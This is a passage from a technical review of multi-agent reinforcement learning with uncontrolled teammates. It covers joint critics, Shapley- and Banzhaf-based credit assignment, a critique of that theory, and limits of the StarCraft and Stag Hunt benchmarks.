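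The experiments used MAT-NAHT and POAM with a central critic. In the matching game, both learned a nearly perfect policy faster with a joint critic. In Stag Hunt, where two agents must act together to catch a stag but one alone can catch a hare, joint critics also sped up learning. They raised MAT-NAHT's returns by 0.20 to 0.50 with all four types of stranger, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. In the battle of eight marines against nine, joint critics raised POAM's return by 0.54 to 1.00 with the five types of stranger, and every difference was significant, but MAT-NAHT showed no significant difference.

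On this evidence, a designer who has the strangers' histories should use them, since they helped in several cases and did no clear harm in any. Work on fully cooperative learning had found that central critics make updates noisier, but it analysed a different quantity. McAlinden and colleagues study the advantage, where the algorithm subtracts a prediction that uses the critic's extra information. Their proofs assume accurate critics, but real critics become accurate only after much training.

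### Dividing credit by Shapley's rules

A mixed team also has a credit problem, because its reward depends partly on agents that the algorithm can't improve. In November 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, approached it with the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a group's earnings among its members. They write the team's value in a given state as a sum over coalitions, which are all the possible non-empty groups of team members:

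team value = Σ k_C (coalitions of controlled agents only) + Σ k_C (coalitions with at least one stranger).

The weight k_C is the extra value that exists only when all members of coalition C are present. Wang and colleagues call the first sum internal cooperation and the second external teamwork. With two Company A robots and one Company B robot, there are seven coalitions, three internal and four external. If the box takes all three robots, its whole value belongs to the coalition of three and is external teamwork. If Company A's two robots can lift a crate and Company B's robot can't help, the crate's value is internal cooperation. In fully cooperative learning, the second sum is empty.

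The Shapley value follows from three rules, or axioms, and each becomes part of a learning algorithm called the Shapley Machine.

- **Efficiency:** the agents' values must add up to the team's value. The algorithm therefore gives agent i the reward Rᵢ = R − Σ (Vⱼ(s) − γVⱼ(s′)), summed over all other agents j. Each bracket is the reward that agent j's critic predicted for this step. If the team earns 1 and the other two critics each predicted 0.3, agent i gets 0.4.
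- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally must get equal values. POAM and IPPO already have a suitable network structure.
- **Linearity:** the value of a weighted sum of games must be the weighted sum of their values. The critic's training target becomes a weighted average of m estimates, the nth of which uses the rewards of the next n steps and then the critic's own prediction.

A second algorithm, the Banzhaf Machine, drops the efficiency rule.

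The theory also sets m to the number of coalitions, 2^M − 1, which is 7 for three agents and 31 for five, and this is the weakest step in the argument. Wang and colleagues pair each coalition with a number of steps, arguing that estimates get noisier with larger coalitions and with more steps. The pairing is reasonable, but the axioms don't require it. For eight and ten agents the formula gives 255 and 1,023, although the paper states 127 and 511. Both exceed the length of an episode, so the researchers used the episode length instead, and on those tasks the Banzhaf Machine is identical to the method it modifies.

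The theory also requires every weight k_C to be positive. The paper derives this from the assumption that two separate groups never lose by joining, but the conclusion doesn't follow for three or more agents. Suppose there are three robots, and any two of them can lift a box worth 1. Each of the three pairs then has a weight of 1, so the coalition of three must have a weight of −2 for the total to be 1, even though no groups lose by joining.

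The algorithms can still be useful even if the theory behind them is incomplete. Wang and colleagues added the Shapley and Banzhaf rules to both POAM and IPPO-NAHT and tested them on POAM's five tasks. For each base method, at least one of the new versions had the best results during training. Setting m to the number of coalitions gave good results in the pursuit task and the battle of five marines against six, though other values sometimes did as well. The Shapley version of POAM did best with strangers from new training runs in every task except the largest battle. With strangers trained by new algorithms, the Banzhaf version was often as good or better, so forcing the agents' values to add up may make them less adaptable. An earlier version of the method, in *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), beat POAM in three tasks and matched it in the two largest battles.

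### What these benchmarks leave out

All these methods except the flocking studies allow N to change, but in the benchmarks M stays the same within each task. An agent trained in a team of five is never tested in a team of six, and no agent joins partway through an episode to replace a teammate. GPL's single learner faces both kinds of change.

The controlled agents are also very similar. In each StarCraft battle, every member of the team is the same kind of unit, which suits methods that share one network. Wang and colleagues warn that POAM may do badly with agents that have different abilities or need very different roles. Company A may well own a forklift and a small sweeper, and dividing work sensibly between them would matter more than it would among ten marines.

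In POAM's five tasks, the strangers were trained together in teams and keep fixed policies. When two or more join an episode, they come from the same team and already share its conventions. In the usual test, they differ from the strangers used in training only in their random seed. Robots from two other companies, however, might clash with each other as well as with Company A's, and people would change their behaviour as they got to know the robots.

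The main score averages over every value of N from 1 to M − 1, which can hide where a method helps. With ten marines, a team with one controlled agent counts as much as a team with nine. A method that greatly improves only the teams where most agents are controlled can therefore score the same as one that slightly improves every team. A company that usually supplies two of a team's ten robots would need to know which kind of method it has.
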